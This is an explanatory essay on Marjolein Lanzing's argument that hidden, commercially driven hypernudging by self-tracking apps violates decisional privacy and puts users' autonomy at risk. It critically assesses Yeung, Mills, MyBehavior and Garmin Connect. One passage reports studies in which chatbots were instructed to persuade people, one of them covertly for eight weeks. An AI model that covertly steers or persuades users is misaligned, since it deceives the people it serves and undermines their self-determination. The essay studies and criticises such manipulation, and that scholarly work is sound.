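# Marjolein Lanzing on Hypernudging and Decisional Privacy in Self-Tracking Technologies

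## Background: self-tracking apps, nudges and two kinds of privacy

Marjolein Lanzing is a philosopher of technology at the University of Amsterdam who works on privacy, surveillance and online manipulation. Her paper *"Strongly Recommended": Revisiting Decisional Privacy to Judge Hypernudging in Self-Tracking Technologies* appeared online in June 2018 and in print in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in September 2019. It is about apps and wearable devices that record what people do and then coach them with personalized prompts to walk further, drink less or sleep longer. Companies sell these products as a way to take charge of one's life. Lanzing argues that some of them work against that aim, because the company behind the app interferes in users' decisions in ways they neither notice nor have reason to expect. She calls this a violation of decisional privacy. The concept comes from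 American law on contraception and abortion, and she spends much of the paper arguing for applying it to software.

Lanzing wrote the paper as a doctoral student. TU Eindhoven's *Personal informatics & Personal health* (2017), a report on a research meeting that March, lists her among the speakers as a PhD student in Philosophy and Ethics. She received her doctorate there in December 2019 with the dissertation *The transparent self* (2019). The paper's central concept comes from the privacy theory of Beate Roessler, one of her supervisors. According to TU Eindhoven's *Life in a time of the quantified self*, the dissertation's main complaint was the gap between what apps promise users and what the companies do with the data. One of its examples was Maya, a menstrual cycle tracking app that sold its users' data to Facebook.

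Lanzing then held a postdoctoral post at Radboud University, where she studied the move of large technology companies into health as part of a project led by the philosopher Tamar Sharon. She is now an assistant professor. According to the University of Amsterdam, her current project (2025–2029) assesses facial recognition and the algorithms that authorities use to detect fraud and direct policing from the standpoint of structural injustice. She is also on the board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation.

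### Self-tracking and nudging

A self-tracking technology is a device or app that records a person's behaviour or body and gives feedback meant to change that behaviour. A Fitbit wristband counts steps and may prompt its wearer to take more, based on the wearer's own record and the performance of other users. Strava logs runs and bicycle rides by GPS and ranks them against those of other athletes, which makes it a social network as well as a tracker. DrinkLess helps people cut down on alcohol. There are similar products for sleep, weight, blood sugar, pregnancy and sex. Most of these products compare the user with the average for their age and sex, a goal the user has set, or a standard from a health body, so the feedback usually includes an assessment of how the user is doing.

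People use these products mainly because they want to improve themselves. Wijnand IJsselsteijn, a professor at Eindhoven who studies how people interact with technology, told Groenenboom (2023) that tracking makes people aware of how their behaviour affects their health. He also warned that users come to think the data give them a complete picture, when the apps are often one-dimensional. The keenest trackers have had their own movement since 2007, the Quantified Self, whose slogan is "self-knowledge through numbers". At one of its conferences, in Amsterdam in 2015, a woman with Parkinson's disease described bringing her own measurements to her neurologist and gaining more say over her doses. Cases like hers are the best argument for the technology, and Lanzing does not dispute them. But some people start tracking because employers or insurers give them trackers or reward them for wearing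 one, which the sociologist Deborah Lupton calls "pushed" self-tracking.

Lanzing borrows two terms from behavioural economics to describe how the feedback influences people. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, and a choice architect is whoever designs or controls that arrangement. A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, a definition popularised in 2008 by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Lanzing gives the example of bright red arrows on the floor that point to the staircase. The arrows are a nudge because more people take the stairs while the lift remains available and free, whereas locking the lift or charging for it would not be a nudge.

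Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging on the ground that it can steer people towards what they would have chosen if weakness of will or some other human failing had not got in the way. A coaching app offers something very close to this. Its user wants to exercise, knows she probably won't, and signs up for help. The app's maker then decides which workout appears at the top of the screen, when the phone buzzes and whose results appear next to hers. Lanzing thinks the comparison with red arrows no longer fits once algorithms continuously rearrange each person's choice architecture using live data about that person and others. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this the hypernudge.

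### Informational privacy

Most criticism of such apps has been about the data and draws on the concept of informational privacy, which means control over who has access to one's personal information, and to what extent. The classic source is Alan Westin's 1967 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* quotes him as describing privacy as people's claim "to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent" others learn about them.

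A rival family of definitions equates privacy with inaccessibility rather than control. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison wrote that a person has perfect privacy when they are completely inaccessible to others. Critics reply that someone who has fallen into a crevasse meets that condition, yet nobody would say they are enjoying privacy. Conversely, a patient's file is still private even though many people in a health system know its contents. The control account is more useful for self-tracking, because people who track themselves disclose a great deal on purpose. If privacy meant being unknown, they would have given it up as soon as they started.

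Control does not settle whether a particular disclosure is wrong. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, judges this by social context. In her account, people have a right to an appropriate flow of personal information, and the norms of each context determine what is appropriate. Each norm specifies the context, the actors, the type of information, and a "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information may pass from one party to another. Suppose a patient gives a doctor a month of heart-rate readings in confidence. If the doctor forwards them to a health insurer, that flow breaks the norm of the clinic, even though the readings are the same and the patient handed them over freely.

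Lanzing follows Westin in defining informational privacy as control over personal information, and draws on Nissenbaum in tying it to reasonable expectations about who will see that information in a given social context. Nissenbaum's theory deals only with information, so it does not directly address how a company might use properly obtained data to influence what a person does next.

### Decisional privacy, from the courts to ways of life

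Decisional privacy is protection against unwanted interference in one's decisions and actions. It began as a legal doctrine about the state. The United States Constitution does not contain the word "privacy", but in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to it when it overturned the convictions of a Planned Parenthood director and a Yale doctor who had given married people advice on contraception. *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972) extended the right to unmarried people. In a passage quoted in vLex's *Right of Privacy*, the Court described it as freedom from intrusion into matters as fundamental as "the decision whether to bear or beget a child". A year later *Roe v. Wade* applied it to abortion, a ruling that stood until 2022. These cases were about who gets to decide. A state that bans contraceptives interferes with a couple's decision even if it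 never learns anything about them.

*Roe* did much to popularize the term "decisional privacy" among philosophers, and Anita Allen, an American philosopher and lawyer, did much to develop the concept, starting with a 1988 book on women's privacy. In *Constitutional Privacy*, a lecture on abortion law, Allen (2008) distinguished privacy as restricted access to people and data from privacy as limits on government regulation of personal decisions. She conceded that many feminists distrust the concept of privacy, because the privacy of the home had long confined women and hidden domestic violence. But she defended it because the courts had used it to give women control over their fertility, and so over the direction of their lives.

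In the lecture, Allen contrasted a "model of privacy", in which women can obtain an abortion without having to satisfy official criteria, with a "model of permission", in which they must meet conditions and follow procedures. She thought the United States was sliding from the first to the second. She objected to outright prohibition, but she was also scathing about opponents of abortion who wanted women counselled, shown instructive videos and then counselled again. Counselling and videos leave the option open, but Allen considered them paternalistic because they treat adult women as people who cannot be trusted to decide. So at least one leading account of decisional privacy already covered steering as well as bans. That makes it a smaller change than it seems to apply the idea to self-tracking apps that coach their users.

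Applying decisional privacy to self-tracking still extends the concept. On the narrow account that grew out of the American cases, decisional privacy protects intimate and life-shaping choices, such as marriage, childrearing and reproduction, from government interference. That account doesn't cover a Fitbit, because its maker is a company and the decision to go for a walk this evening is far less intimate or life-shaping than the decision to have a child.

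Roessler's account is much wider. She divides privacy into three dimensions, each a form of control over access. Informational privacy concerns what others know about a person, local privacy concerns the home, and decisional privacy concerns a person's decisions and ways of acting. Roessler (2007) grants that "access" to a decision is a metaphor, and gives the right to object to a decision as an example. Decisional privacy covers religion and the choice of a partner, but also everyday conduct and whole ways of life. Everybody has a duty to respect it, not just the state. According to Roessler's *Three Dimensions of Privacy*, this largely means that other people should show reserve, even indifference, towards the private side of a life that someone leads in public. The justification is that a self-determining person is at least part-author of her own biography, and can therefore tell others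 that some things are none of their business. On this account, an unwelcome remark about what someone eats can violate decisional privacy, even if the speaker forbids nothing.

A concept this wide raises two worries. The first is that almost any comment by anyone would count as a violation. Roessler replies that social convention limits the claim and that people constantly renegotiate the limits. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to be decided case by case. The second worry is that this may not be privacy at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, European lawyers and philosophers treat abortion and same-sex marriage as matters of personal freedom rather than privacy. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that even the familiar right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, such as property rights and rights over one's own person, though this view has found more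 critics than followers. Still, anyone who objects to an app on grounds of decisional privacy has to show that the concept explains something that freedom or autonomy would not.

Lanzing commits to neither account but assumes the broad one for the purposes of the paper. Her verdict on self-tracking therefore depends on that assumption. A reader who accepts only the narrow account can agree with everything she writes about the technology and still deny that a fitness company has violated anyone's decisional privacy. In a later chapter on period-tracking apps (*Our Bodies, Our Data, Our Choices*, 2025), Lanzing retold the history from *Roe* through Allen to Roessler and still wrote only that one could argue that decisional privacy covers behaviour and lifestyle.

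### What the later paper adds to "The Transparent Self"

Lanzing's first article on self-tracking, "The Transparent Self", does not use the concept of decisional privacy. It was published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2016, three years before the dissertation of the same name. The article starts from a conflict between two beliefs. Self-trackers think that disclosing more about themselves gives them more control over their lives, while many philosophers of privacy think that an autonomous life depends on control over disclosure.

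Lanzing argued that users misjudge this conflict because they think of a tracker as a kind of diary or an extension of the doctor's office. Diarists choose what to write down and for whom, but a tracker's designers choose what it measures, and the data may reach an audience nobody has specified. Doctors have legal and professional duties to keep confidences, whereas a tracking company is mostly bound by a privacy policy it wrote itself. The products also encourage disclosure. Strava's leaderboards and badges reward people for logging more, and some wearers feel a loss when they take a device off because their record will have a gap. Lanzing called the result decontextualisation, meaning that information leaves the setting in which people shared it.

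Lanzing's main example is an invented employee, Charles, whose employer gives him a tracker and free health insurance. Charles assumes that only he, and perhaps his physician, can see his data. The employer reads the data, learns that Charles has diabetes, and starts looking for a pretext to dismiss him. If Charles had found out about the monitoring, he could have stopped tracking, restricted what he recorded, or faked the data by lending the device to someone else. In each case he would have been changing his behaviour because he was being watched. Lanzing also argues that his autonomy suffers even if the employer never looks, because the employer could look at any time. She therefore proposes giving users finer control over where their data go and the means to anonymise or delete them.

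The 2016 article treats prompts and rewards mainly as ways to get people to reveal more. In the later paper, Lanzing also objects to the steering itself. A user might knowingly share her step counts with one company, which passes them to nobody. This raises little concern about informational privacy alone. But the company might then use those counts to work out when she is most likely to give in to a suggestion, and time its prompts to suit its own revenue. No information has leaked, and the remedies proposed in 2016 would not help her much, since she agreed to let the company have the data. Lanzing later argues that this too can be a privacy violation, of a second kind, and that in practice the two kinds tend to reinforce each other.

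Lanzing makes her case in four steps, and anyone judging a particular app can follow them in the same order. The first is to establish whether the app's feedback is hypernudging or only ordinary nudging. The second is to work out what decisional privacy protects that informational privacy does not. The third is to ask whether the app violates these two kinds of privacy and so compromises its user's autonomy. The last is to consider the objections that users get a fair benefit in exchange for their data, that they consented, and that they could stop using the app.

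## Deciding whether an app hypernudges its users

### How a hypernudge works

A speed hump and Google Maps both steer drivers without forcing them. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares the two to show what changes when live data drive a nudge. A driver can take the hump at full speed if she accepts the jolt and possible damage to her car, and she can ignore an instruction to turn left. But the hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding cars, and it has no further effect on her once she has crossed it. If she misses the left turn, Google Maps works out a new route from her position and the current traffic, and gives her another instruction.

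Yeung describes hypernudging as a feedback loop that runs in three directions. The software adjusts what a person sees in response to her behaviour and to changes in her surroundings. It also sends data about her to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for other purposes. And it adjusts her options based on trends across all users. Suppose a walking app sends someone a prompt at six o'clock and she ignores it. The app might try eight o'clock the next day, and the company now has a record of when she ignores prompts. If thousands of other people respond better to a message about sleep, she may get that message too.

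The term "hypernudge" covers only systems that leave the final decision to the user. Yeung contrasts them with automated decisions, such as a payday lender's software approving or refusing a loan. An insurer's program that sets premiums from step counts therefore isn't a hypernudge, however much live data it uses.

### Lanzing's three features as questions

Lanzing separates hypernudges from ordinary nudges by three features, which she calls dynamism, predictive capacity and hiddenness. They translate into questions that one can ask of an app:

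- Does the app keep rearranging what this user sees, using live data about her and about other people? (dynamism)
- Does its software learn from users' responses and predict what will influence this user next? (predictive capacity)
- Is it hard for her to tell that the app is steering her, who is behind it and what they want? (hiddenness)

Lanzing thinks hiddenness matters most. Prompts and rankings blend into the app, so people don't notice them as attempts at influence, and they don't realise that the choice architect is a company with something to sell. She considers this hiddenness inherent in the technology, which seems too strong. Users of Google Maps, one of her own examples, know that it is directing them, since they asked it to, though they can't see why it recommends one route over another. An app can be clearly dynamic and predictive while hiding little, so it makes more sense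 to treat hiddenness as a matter of degree than as a condition that every hypernudge must meet.

These features matter to Lanzing because they undermine the safeguards that Thaler himself proposed for nudging. In a 2015 newspaper column, he wrote that a nudge should be transparent and never misleading, and that opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with a single click. There should also be good reason to believe that the encouraged behaviour will benefit the person. Lanzing argues that hiddenness defeats the criteria of transparency and benefit. A user who doesn't notice the steering can't hold anyone to account for it, and if she doesn't know the company's reasons, she can't check whether they are good for her. All three features make opting out harder. Live personalization and prediction make the prompts harder to resist, hiddenness means she may not know there is anything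 to refuse, and often the only way out is to stop using the service.

The argument about benefit is weaker than the other two. A company that profits when its users walk more may still be right that walking is good for them, and users can check this without seeing its business plan. Lanzing's point is stronger when the company's interests may conflict with its users' interests, for example when an app recommends an insurance policy.

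### Two borderline cases

In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) discusses text messages that remind American high-school students to apply for financial aid. Depending on her progress, a student is reminded to start the application, to finish it, or, once it's finished, to check the supporting documents. School districts can send these texts with the messaging system they already have and a short script that reads the status of each application. Mills concludes that the texts are personalized but not hypernudges. Applying the questions above leads to the same conclusion, because the texts go out periodically, depend only on the student's own progress, and involve no prediction about what would influence her.

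Lanzing's example of a social media feed is harder to classify. Out of every hundred posts, an algorithm may show a user ten, and the user never learns what the other ninety were. Lanzing says that the libertarian half of Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging therefore doesn't apply to hypernudging, because it depends on all options remaining available. She adds that one could even argue that this is coercion. But a feed that removes options isn't a nudge, so calling it a "hypernudge" is misleading because the word suggests a stronger kind of nudge.

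The answer depends on whether the user can still reach the ninety posts. Yeung observes that search engine users are free to look through hundreds of thousands of results but rarely get beyond the first page or two. That is still a nudge, though a strong one. If a user can't find the missing posts by scrolling, searching or changing a setting, the company has removed options, and the usual defence of nudging doesn't apply. The software may be equally dynamic and predictive in both cases, so whether the user can reach the posts needs checking separately.

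The problem mostly doesn't arise with self-tracking apps, because the options that matter are outside the app. If a coaching app lists only three of forty workouts, its users can still go for a swim. The problem does arise when people depend on an app or website to learn that an option exists. People can't apply for jobs they haven't heard of, for example, and Lanzing mentions evidence that Google showed adverts for highly paid jobs to women less often than to men.

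### Mills's objections and his definition

Mills assesses Lanzing's features from the standpoint of behavioural science and keeps only some of them. He separates personalization from the rest of dynamism and argues that it is not distinctive. Behavioural economists already had a reason to want it, because a nudge that helps people on average can still harm some of them, which Sunstein calls the problem of heterogeneity. A speed hump that spared ambulances would be a better nudge by ordinary standards, and the student-aid texts achieve something similar with very little data. Mills does accept that hypernudges are new in how fast they change and how many sources of data they draw on. These two features support each other, because a prompt that changes every minute yields far more feedback about what works than one that changes once a term.

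Mills gives hiddenness much less weight. Several experiments have found that nudges still work when the choice architect discloses them, although critics of nudging often assume that nudges work best when people don't notice them. Mills knew of no such experiment on hypernudges. He also thinks most people understand that a company like Google acts in its own financial interest, but he grants that they struggle to understand how liking a post or searching for a term changes what they see later. This is less of a problem with nudges that stay the same.

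The experiments show that a nudge can work without being hidden, but this doesn't really answer Lanzing's complaint that hiding it is wrong. If companies would lose little by disclosing that they steer users, they have less excuse for hiding it.

Recent work on chatbots also suggests that disclosure sometimes reduces influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Telling them so beforehand and showing them the instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, whereas a label alone made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants in total, in which even a general warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade gave some protection. Both papers tested political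 arguments rather than prompts to go for a walk, but they are a reason not to assume that a coaching app would work just as well if it explained its maker's commercial aims.

Mills proposes that hypernudges are "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". On this view, a hypernudge is an arrangement of many nudges rather than a special type of nudge, and it stands out because it keeps responding to what the user does. If a driver ignores an instruction from Google Maps, the app keeps giving her instructions until she complies or switches it off, whereas a speed hump has no further effect once she has driven over it.

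Mills accepts Lanzing's point about opting out, and quotes her claim that users often cannot escape a hypernudge without quitting the service. He adds that some services are harder to quit than others. Turning off Google Maps is easy, but people who leave Facebook or TikTok also lose the social side of those services. The same is presumably true of Strava. Mills uses the term "burden of avoidance" for everything users must give up or do to avoid a hypernudge, including the effort of turning down one prompt after another.

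This suggests a fourth question for judging an app, which is what happens when the user says no. If she can turn off the coaching and keep her step count, Lanzing's objection about opting out has little force. This question is also the easiest of the four to check, since anyone with the app can decline a suggestion and see what happens.

Mills's definition also has a weakness, because its wording seems to cover the student-aid texts, which are a series of nudges that change over time and respond to feedback. The texts don't fit his further description of hypernudges as changing as quickly as possible and relying on methods such as machine learning. But speed and sophistication are matters of degree, and real apps often fall somewhere in between.

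### MyBehavior and Garmin Connect

Lanzing gives MyBehavior, an app from Cornell University, as one example of where self-tracking was heading. *Automated Personalized Feedback for Physical Activity and Dietary Behavior Change* (Rabbi, Pfammatter and colleagues, 2015) describes how it worked. The phone's motion sensor and GPS recorded when users walked, ran, drove or stayed still, and users logged their meals by hand. The software grouped similar events, such as repeated walks along the same route, and each morning produced ten suggestions for activity and ten for food.

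The software chose its suggestions with a multi-armed bandit, a standard type of algorithm that balances options that have worked before against options that might work better. Nine-tenths of the suggestions came from things the user already did often. For activities, the software multiplied frequency by calories burned, so a half-hour walk to work several times a week ranked above a rare trip to the gym. The remaining tenth came from things the user seldom did. If she took one up, the software began to treat it as a regular habit and suggested it more.

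The first trial lasted three weeks and had 17 participants, most of them students. Nobody received suggestions in the first week. After that, nine people got MyBehavior's suggestions and eight got generic advice from a fitness professional, such as "walk for 30 minutes". By the third week, the MyBehavior group was walking about ten minutes a day more than in the first week, while the other group had not changed. The difference in walking was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the difference in diet was not significant. In *MyBehavior*, Rabbi, Aung and colleagues (2015) also describe a second study, which lasted 14 weeks and found significant improvements in both activity and calorie intake. But the app's developers ran both studies, and the second had only 16 users, according to Comstock in *Cornell researchers use personalized algorithm in weight loss app*.

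MyBehavior clearly had predictive capacity, but it was less dynamic than Google Maps because it drew up its list of suggestions once a day and relied on the user's own history rather than on what similar people had done. It also hid very little, since the suggestions appeared as a plain list and participants knew they were testing an app meant to help with exercise and diet. One man found that it kept suggesting football with friends who had moved away. *Automated Mobile Systems for Personalized Health Feedback* (Rabbi Shuvo, 2016) describes a later version in which users could dismiss a suggestion or move it up or down the list. So an app can learn what works on each person and still come fairly close to meeting Thaler's criteria. Lanzing criticizes only apps that companies and governments run, so MyBehavior matters to her argument mainly as a sign of what a company could do with the same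 method.

Garmin Connect is the commercial app for Garmin's fitness bands. Sax (2021) reports the messages it sent him in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, his dissertation on for-profit health apps. In one, the app predicted that he would take only 5,600 steps that day and advised a walk in the next few hours. In another, it told him that 67% of people of his age and sex had slept more than he had over the past month. The app also kept adjusting his daily step goal without disclosing how. Some messages contained native advertising, meaning adverts in the same style as the advice around them. For example, a tip about steps might come with an advert for shoes.

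Sax calls this "proto-hypernudging". The advice differed from user to user and from moment to moment, but its look and tone seemed to be the same for everyone, and the adverts matched only the general topic. He expected the next step to be testing different tones and layouts on each user, and working out when she was most susceptible to a sales message presented as health advice. Google was already offering app developers tools for this, which let them track users' responses in real time and change an app's appearance for particular groups.

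Garmin Connect was more dynamic than MyBehavior, since it reacted during the day and compared Sax with other people. Its predictions are harder to classify, because it forecast how many steps he would take, but nothing he received showed that it could forecast which message would get him to take more. A hypernudge would owe its effectiveness to the second kind of prediction. The app steered him openly and usually gave a reason, but it did not make its commercial purpose plain. Sax could only presume that a clinic whose wellness tips appeared in the app had a business arrangement with Garmin. Predictive capacity is also hard for outsiders to judge, because screenshots show what an app sends but not how its software chose it.

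### How powerful the steering is

Yeung calls hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful", and Lanzing largely adopts this description. Lanzing cites research in which tailored health messages changed behaviour more than generic ones, but that finding falls well short of showing extraordinary power.

The evidence on health apps is weak. Taniar, King and colleagues (2026), in *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine*, reviewed 52 studies of digital nudges, mostly for diet and exercise. Messages had mixed results. Tailored texts reduced snacking in one study, but daily texts with exercise videos didn't help remote workers in another. Users risked getting so used to warnings that they ignored them, and interest in activity trackers declined over time. Some of the most consistent results came from ordinary nudges in online grocery shops and school canteens, which changed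 the order of products or the default choice.

More than half of the studies had fewer than 50 participants. Taniar and colleagues also criticize the studies for not tailoring nudges to individual profiles, so the review hardly tests hypernudging. It gives good reason to doubt that digital prompts are powerful in general, but doesn't show what live personalization would add. The reviewers expect AI coaches based on language models to make nudges more adaptive, and call for trials to test whether they work.

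Users can also resist prompts. *I guess I was surprised by an app telling an adult* (2021) reports on eight physically active people who wore a Fitbit, a MiFit or an Apple Watch for four to six weeks and then talked to researchers about the prompts. They weighed each prompt against their circumstances and trusted their own sense of their bodies over the data, although some prompts left them confused or anxious. These findings help correct the picture of users as passive, but people can only describe the prompts they noticed, and Lanzing worries most about those that users don't notice.

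*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert steering on a much larger scale, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also shows that open persuasion by AI can be very strong, since the experts included four world debating champions. These results are a problem for the view that influence is especially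 powerful when it is hidden.

The result may not carry over to health habits. The chatbot could only try to persuade people when economic policy came up, whereas a fitness app can send prompts every day. The chatbot also argued against what people believed, while a coaching app mostly pushes people towards something they already want to do, so it only has to prompt them when a walk seems manageable. Finally, the experiment compared covert with open persuasion, which doesn't isolate the effect of software that learns which prompts work on which person.

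Other differences suggest that health apps have less influence. Walking more every day takes more effort than changing an answer on a survey, and people get tired of reminders. The claim that health apps have extraordinary power is unproven, and the ten extra minutes of walking in the first MyBehavior trial are a more realistic guide to what personalized prompts have achieved. But Yeung is also worried about scale. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas a company like Facebook can steer millions of people at once, so even a small average effect could change what many of them do.

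## Deciding whether the steering violates decisional privacy and compromises autonomy

### What Yeung's two rights leave out

An app can hypernudge people without wronging them. Yeung thinks hypernudging most clearly implicates the right to informational privacy, because the software has to monitor people continuously to work. On this view, whether the app wrongs users depends largely on whether they authorised the monitoring, and data protection law mostly treats clicking to accept a notice as authorisation. Yeung doubts that this is real consent. One study she cites estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they accept. A notice with enough detail to inform people would overwhelm them, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Companies also collect data in the hope of finding uses for it later, so they often can't state the purpose when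 they ask for consent.

Yeung adds a separate right not to be deceived. Someone who agrees to share her data hasn't agreed to let a company use it to deceive her. Yeung's example is a cafeteria manager who displays healthy food more prominently and puts up a sign explaining why. The sign may remove the deception, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. She then imagines Facebook favouring certain election candidates in its news feeds. A notice that the algorithm promotes Facebook's commercial success wouldn't authorise this, because users still wouldn't know what the company was leaving out. A notice that admitted the political bias might, provided users read it.

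Yeung observes that liberal political theory offers little criticism once a company has disclosed its techniques and users have properly agreed to them. Lanzing's concept of decisional privacy covers more, because it explains what is wrong with using data to interfere in someone's decisions, while informational privacy explains what is wrong with collecting it. In *The drawbacks of the digital era*, an interview in TU Eindhoven's magazine Cursor, Lanzing gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used personal information from Facebook to influence voters without their realising it.

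Lanzing appeals to decisional privacy, not just autonomy, because decisional privacy depends on relationships. A partner may comment on how someone raises their children, but a boss may not, even if the boss makes the same remark and it changes nothing. The two remarks could have the same effect on the parent's autonomy, so autonomy alone doesn't explain why only the boss's is inappropriate. This is a good defence of the concept. It also implies, though Lanzing doesn't draw this out, that interference can violate decisional privacy without being hidden, since the boss speaks openly.

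### Lanzing's test as questions

Lanzing doesn't present her test as a checklist, but her discussion supplies five questions:

- Who is steering the user, and what do they gain from it?
- Which area of life does the decision belong to?
- Could the user reasonably expect this party to influence her decisions in that area, or did she invite it to?
- Can she control who learns about her decisions?
- Can she control who uses that information to influence her later decisions?

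Whether steering is appropriate depends partly on the combination of who is steering and which area of life is involved. A streaming service can reasonably recommend a thriller and a doctor can reasonably bring up a patient's drinking, but it would be odd the other way round. Lanzing adds that the more significant a decision is, the stronger the claim to keep others out of it.

On control over information, Lanzing cites the We-Vibe, a vibrator whose app recorded how customers used it and linked the records to their email addresses without their knowledge. She also imagines an employer who has location data and asks an employee why he was out at two in the morning before an important meeting. On control over influence, she objects that users can't find out why they are seeing a particular exercise programme or a higher insurance premium, and often don't know who chose it.

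### How the two kinds of privacy affect each other

Lanzing argues that violations of informational and decisional privacy tend to reinforce each other. For example, a drink-tracking app might record that a user had four glasses of wine on Friday and show her an offer on Saturday morning. If she opens it, the company learns that she is receptive after a heavy evening and can time the next offer to influence her decisions more effectively.

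To support the general link between informational and decisional privacy, Lanzing relies on *A Typology of Privacy* (Koops et al., 2017), which compares constitutional law and privacy scholarship in nine jurisdictions. It distinguishes eight basic types of privacy, including bodily, spatial and decisional privacy, and treats informational privacy as an aspect of all eight. Bodily privacy, for example, covers both who may touch someone's body and who may see their genetic data. Lanzing also quotes the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew, who argues that people often worry about what others know because of what others could do with that knowledge.

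Koops and colleagues support Lanzing only up to a point. They show that every type of privacy has an informational side, but this is a conceptual point and can't establish that a particular app's software creates the feedback loop, which has to be checked for each app. They also treat intimate decisions, mainly about sex and procreation, as the typical case of decisional privacy, which is narrower than Lanzing's version. But they note that the European Court of Human Rights protects people's ability to live "in a manner of one's own choosing", which would cover decisions about drinking or exercise.

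The two violations can also occur separately. A thief who copies the drinking log may never try to influence anyone, and the boss with views on childrearing may need no data beyond office gossip. So it's worth asking separately about control over information and control over influence, even if a commercial app will often fail on both.

### The alcohol example

Lanzing's most useful case is an algorithm that gives a user feedback on reducing her alcohol intake. It recommends three self-help books, a visit to a physician (with three nearby to choose from) and several insurance policies. Lanzing accepts that the user can still plan her life as she pleases, but calls this a violation of decisional privacy because a company with a financial interest is influencing decisions about health, where people don't reasonably expect commercial interference. The user is also unaware of the algorithm and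 the motives behind it.

This verdict covers all the recommendations together, but they differ. Someone who installs an app to help her drink less has invited feedback on her drinking, and a self-help book on the subject seems to fall within that invitation. Her request for help doesn't extend to insurance policies, and offering her one uses her record to make a sale. So the same app can violate her decisional privacy with one recommendation and respect it with another, and it makes more sense to apply the test to each kind of recommendation than to the app as a whole.

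Suppose a physician makes the same recommendations. Whether she violates the user's decisional privacy depends on her relationship to the user, not on her medical degree alone. If she is the user's own doctor, raising the subject of alcohol is part of her job, and she can suggest a book or a clinic without violating it. Recommending insurance policies would still be strange. If she knows about the drinking only because the app sent her the log without asking the user, the user's informational privacy has suffered, even though a doctor should give such advice. A physician at a dinner party has no more business commenting on a stranger's drinking than any other guest.

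Now suppose the company is back but is open about its motives. Next to each policy, it states that the insurer pays it a commission and that the user is seeing the offer because of her drinking log. This deals with the deception that worries Yeung. It is less clear whether it removes Lanzing's violation, because she is inconsistent about whether hiddenness is part of the violation. In the alcohol example, she mentions the user's ignorance as a further problem, after the company's motives and the area of life. But when she later answers an objection, she says a violation occurs when a party the user shouldn't expect interferes and it is unclear how and why.

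The example of the boss who comments openly on childrearing suggests that disclosure alone isn't enough. Letting the user switch off the insurance offers and keep the log would help much more. If she knew what the offers were and left them on, she would have allowed the company to make them.

Lanzing's test also has no step for deciding whether a violation is justified. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, list four conditions that well-meant interference with an adult's choices should meet: the person would otherwise suffer a substantial and preventable harm, the interference is highly likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive method would work. If the log shows someone drinking dangerously, an unrequested prompt to see a doctor might meet these conditions, but insurance offers would not because they don't prevent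 the harm.

### From privacy to autonomy

Lanzing's argument that hypernudging compromises autonomy runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous person governs her life by reasons and values she recognises as her own.
2. To do this, she needs some control over who knows about her decisions and who interferes in them.
3. Hidden, commercially driven hypernudging takes both kinds of control away from her.
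4. It therefore compromises her autonomy.

Three arguments support the second step. Roessler argues that without decisional privacy people can't carry out their decisions and life plans. Ruth Gavison points out that privacy protects people from ridicule and hostile reactions, which would otherwise push them to conform. Lanzing also draws on the philosopher Stanley Benn to argue that people under this kind of surveillance can no longer be sure whether they are acting on their own reasons or on a manipulator's.

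The last step of the argument works only if losing this control always reduces a person's autonomy, but Lanzing herself accepts that a violation of decisional privacy needn't involve an immediate loss of autonomy. Such a violation can make a person's autonomy less secure without reducing it.

In the abstract, Lanzing writes that hypernudging self-tracking technologies compromise autonomy, but in the conclusion she writes only that they "might", and that hypernudges "may" violate both kinds of privacy under certain conditions. The argument supports the weaker claim that hidden commercial steering puts users' autonomy at risk. Whether it reduces a particular user's autonomy is a further question.

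Lanzing calls decisional privacy a precondition for autonomy, which fits most of her paper. At one point, though, she calls both kinds of privacy "constitutive" of autonomy, and Roessler calls decisional privacy a constituent part of an autonomous life. Treating decisional privacy as part of autonomy might rescue the stronger claim, but every violation would then reduce autonomy at least a little, which is hard to square with Lanzing's concession. It would also weaken her case for a separate concept.

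Laitinen and Sahlgren also treat privacy as something people need for autonomy rather than a component of it. They find it implausible that machine recommendations inherently undermine autonomy. An open recommendation gives people another option to consider, and any damage to autonomy comes from contingent factors such as opacity and lost privacy. In their view, personalising recommendations and updating them continuously doesn't change what they are, though it can make other problems worse. But they cite Lanzing on both kinds of privacy and agree that some self-tracking apps could count as manipulative.

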